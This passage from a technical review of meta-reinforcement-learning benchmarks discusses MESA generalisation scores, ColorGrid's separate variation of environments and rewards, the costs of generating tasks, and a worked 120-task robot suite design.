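Of the suite's 1,021 tasks, 736 are extras that reuse the training verbs with different objects, so the total overstates its variety. The suite's main strength is its four separate tests of generalisation. The scores below are for π0.5, a model pretrained on robot data and the best of the seven that Wilcox and colleagues trained on MESA. The last column shows how often the robot did the right job, counting only episodes in which it completed one of the possible jobs.

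| Single-arm test | Success | Right job, if it completed any |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks in new scenes | 62.8% | 87.6% |
| Objects on the other half of the table | 68.6% | 84.5% |
| New objects of a known kind | 55.4% | 76.9% |
| New combinations of known steps | 46.7% | 81.5% |
| New kinds of object | 26.4% | 44.1% |

When Wilcox and colleagues compared the same tasks with and without moved objects, the models generally did worse with the objects moved. The model's overall average was higher on the position test than on the training test, but the two averages cover different sets of tasks, 10 in the position test and 70 in the training test. Interpreting a held-out score therefore requires a matched score from training, which ML10 doesn't provide.

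The last column helps explain the failures. Judging by the figures, π0.5 completed some job in about 60% of episodes with new kinds of object, compared with 72% on its training tasks. It could still move things, but more than half the time it moved the wrong thing. When it failed on new combinations, it usually completed nothing. A meta-RL suite could record the same information by checking whether an agent that fails its task has completed another one.

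MESA also gives some evidence against simply adding tasks. Wilcox and colleagues doubled the training data by adding demonstrations of the 736 extra tasks, but kept the number of training steps the same. π0.5's results did not change significantly on any test. An earlier model, π0, improved from 42.2% to 54.4% on new positions but fell from 11.6% to 8.7% on new kinds of object. The extra tasks may have added too little variety, since they introduced new objects but no new verbs. The models also trained less on each task, and both had already learned from a large robot dataset. They learned by imitation, so a meta-RL agent might respond differently.

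### Varying environments and rewards separately

A new Meta-World family usually brings both a new object and a new reward function. Grigsby and colleagues separated these two changes in ColorGrid, a simple navigation problem. The agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid. Each cell has a random reward between −10 and 10, which the agent receives at every step it spends there. Its best plan is to find the cell with the highest reward and stay there.

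The tasks are hard because the agent can't see its true position. A hidden map gives every cell a false location. The reported position changes smoothly within a cell but can jump to the other side of the grid when the agent crosses into the next one. A task combines one map, which sets the environment, with one set of payoffs, which sets the reward function. The agent has six episodes of 80 steps to work out both.

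There are 81 factorial possible maps, about $6 \times 10^{120}$, so no agent can train on more than a tiny share of them. Grigsby and colleagues generated 10,000 maps for training and another 10,000 for testing, and the same numbers of payoff sets. Any map works with any set of payoffs, so the training maps and payoffs alone give 100 million possible tasks.

They then varied the number of training maps and the number of training payoffs separately. The meta-RL agent was a version of RL² that can learn from stored data, and it trained on recordings of random movement. Its score was its return divided by that of an oracle that jumps straight to the best cell, so an agent that has to search and travel will normally score below 1.

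Adding either maps or payoffs improved the agent's results on held-out tasks, but closing the gap between training and test tasks took a diverse mixture of both. This makes sense because an agent trained on only one map can memorise it and learn only how to search for the best cell, which won't work on a new map. If there is only one set of payoffs, the best cell is always in the same real place, so the agent can learn to go there without comparing rewards. It then goes to the wrong cell when the payoffs change.

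Behaviour foundation models, the agents trained without rewards that MetaBFM builds on, had a different weakness. They adapted to new rewards when trained on a single map but failed completely when trained on several. They recovered when Grigsby and colleagues added a network that estimates the hidden map from the agent's recent movements. Training on a wider range of environments can therefore make an agent worse if it cannot tell them apart.

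The recordings put the meta-RL agent at a disadvantage. On a smaller 5-by-5 grid, it did much better when it collected its own experience. The gaps in the main experiment may therefore be larger than they would be in normal meta-RL training.

### How far the grid can guide robot suites

ColorGrid gives a good reason to pair each object in a robot suite with several objectives. Meta-World does this for some objects, such as a door that the agent must open, close, lock or unlock, but most of its objects have only one or two tasks. An agent could also have to leave a drawer half open, or put a block in it by the end of the episode.

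Grigsby and colleagues' simulated walker had many bodies in training but only one reward, for walking forward. The conventional meta-RL agent failed on new rewards, much as the ColorGrid results would suggest.

A designer can't use ColorGrid to work out how many objects or objectives a robot needs. Moving between cells takes almost no skill, so an agent that knows where to go can get there, but a robot may work out that it should turn a lever and still be unable to do it. ColorGrid's test tasks also come from the same random generator as its training tasks, whereas nobody has a generator for every kind of object a robot might encounter.

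A small experiment could check whether the main result also holds for robots. A researcher could train three agents on 16 tasks each. The first would train on 16 objects with one objective, the second on one object with 16 objectives, and the third on four objects with four objectives each. If mixing objects and objectives matters for robots too, the third agent should do best on a new object with a new objective.

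### What wider suites cost

Writing reward functions probably takes the most effort. Grigsby and colleagues argue that environments are getting easier to generate, thanks to fast simulators, code written by language models and AI models that simulate whole worlds. Reward functions that cover all the behaviour a designer wants are still difficult to write, and Meta-World's designers needed fifty of them for V2 alone.

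Building tasks from parts reduces this work. CompoSuite gives rewards in stages, such as reaching the object, grasping it and lifting it, and tasks with the same objective share the same stages. MESA uses no rewards and instead checks logical conditions in software, such as whether the apple is on the plate. These checks are enough to score a robot that imitates demonstrations, but using them as rewards would make reinforcement learning very difficult because the rewards would be so sparse.

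Software can also generate tasks that are impossible or trivial. A wall may block the only route to the goal, or the object may start at the goal. A designer can remove tasks that no script or specially trained agent can solve, and tasks that an agent solves by moving at random. But this can also remove tasks that are merely hard. In CompoSuite, specialist agents trained for 10 million steps per task succeeded only about 40% of the time, though with longer training they might have solved many of the tasks they failed.

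In MTBench's walking tasks, each type of terrain has a difficulty setting, and the robot moves to a harder version once it gets at least 80% of the way through. With this gradual training, the basic agent got through 68% of the hard courses on average, compared with 55% without it. *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning* concludes that existing generators weren't good enough for tasks made of several parts. Its generator, CoDE, builds sets of web pages or rooms, and agents trained with it succeeded four times as often as those trained with the strongest alternative.

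The most ambitious generators create whole worlds from rules. XLand, where the agent AdA learned, is the best-known example, and XLand-MiniGrid applies the idea to a much simpler grid. Alchemy generates puzzles loosely based on chemistry. These generators show that meta-RL doesn't have to depend on a short list of tasks, but they leave out most of the physical difficulty of handling objects. They can also be expensive to build. Grigsby and colleagues point out that AdA took a team of developers and a commercial game engine, and call such projects rare exceptions.

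With so many tasks, the average also becomes harder to interpret. If 90% of the tasks from a generator involve pushing, an agent that can only push may score 90%. With fifty named families, a reader can at least look up how an agent did on drawers. A generated suite can keep this advantage if it records the parts of every task and reports the results for each part.

### Changing the robot's body

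McLean and colleagues suggest adding different robot bodies as another way to widen the range of tasks. An agent that can open a drawer with one arm would then have to open it with a longer arm, or one with different joints.

The choice of actions determines how hard it is for an agent to adapt to a different arm. Meta-World's actions move the gripper rather than the joints, so replacing the arm might make little difference to the agent. CompoSuite's actions set the joint angles directly, so the same action puts the gripper in different places on different arms. All four of its arms have seven joints, so each action has the same number of values. A suite with a two-armed robot or a five-fingered hand would lose the shared interface that lets one network run on every task.

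In MESA's two-armed tests, Wilcox and colleagues trained models to do a job with one arm, then rearranged the scene so that the other arm had to do it. The models did fairly well when they only had to pick something up and put it down, or pass it from one arm to the other. They did much worse with objects such as drawers and doors, where the gripper must touch a moving part in the right place. Since the two arms have the same design, transfer to a different kind of arm would probably be harder still.

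### A worked design with 120 tasks

Suppose a designer wants to test several kinds of generalisation in one suite. The suite has six objects (a block, a can, a mug, a carton, a jar and a top-heavy bottle) and five actions (pushing the object to a goal, lifting it to a point in the air, putting it on a shelf, dropping it in a bin, and laying it on its side at a goal). It also has four obstacle layouts (no wall, a wall before the object, a wall before the goal, and both walls). Combining these gives $6 \times 5 \times 4 = 120$ task families, each with its own range of positions.

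The designer keeps the bottle and the action of laying things down entirely out of training. That leaves five objects and four actions, or 20 pairs. The designer also holds out four of these pairs, one for each action and each with a different object. For each of the remaining 16 pairs, the agent trains with three obstacle layouts and sees the fourth only in the test, so the training set has 48 families.

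| What is new in the test | Families | Example | What success would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions only | the 48 from training | pushing the can to a new spot | the agent can handle new positions in a known family |
| The combination of object, action and layout | 16 | lifting the jar past both walls, after practising every two of these parts together | it can recombine familiar parts |
| The pairing of object and action | 16 | lifting the mug, after lifting other objects and pushing the mug | it can handle a close new family |
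| The object | 16 | pushing the bottle | it can learn how an unfamiliar object behaves |
| The action | 20 | laying the can on its side | it can learn a new kind of task with familiar objects |
| The object and the action | 4 | laying the bottle on its side | it can do both at once |

The agent gets no label for the object or action, and the goal is hidden. The results must include its success on each attempt, because an agent that pushes the bottle correctly the first time may just be using its ordinary pushing skill. The top-heavy bottle should make this less likely, since it falls over if the agent pushes it like a can. A pushing specialist should also attempt the tasks with the new action. If the specialist often knocks the can over at the goal by accident, success on that task is weak evidence of learning.

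All 16 new-object families use the same bottle, so they test one new object under 16 conditions. The designer can improve on this by training six agents, holding out a different object for each and varying the held-out action too. Six runs are enough for every object and action to be new at least once.

The design's main weakness is that training includes only four actions, despite having 20 combinations of object and layout. An agent could learn to recognise four reward functions and never learn to respond to a fifth, as the walker did with its single reward. Adding a seventh object would create 20 more families with little new reward code, while adding a sixth action would create 24 but require someone to write and check its reward function. If ColorGrid is a reliable guide, adding the action would be a better use of the designer's time.
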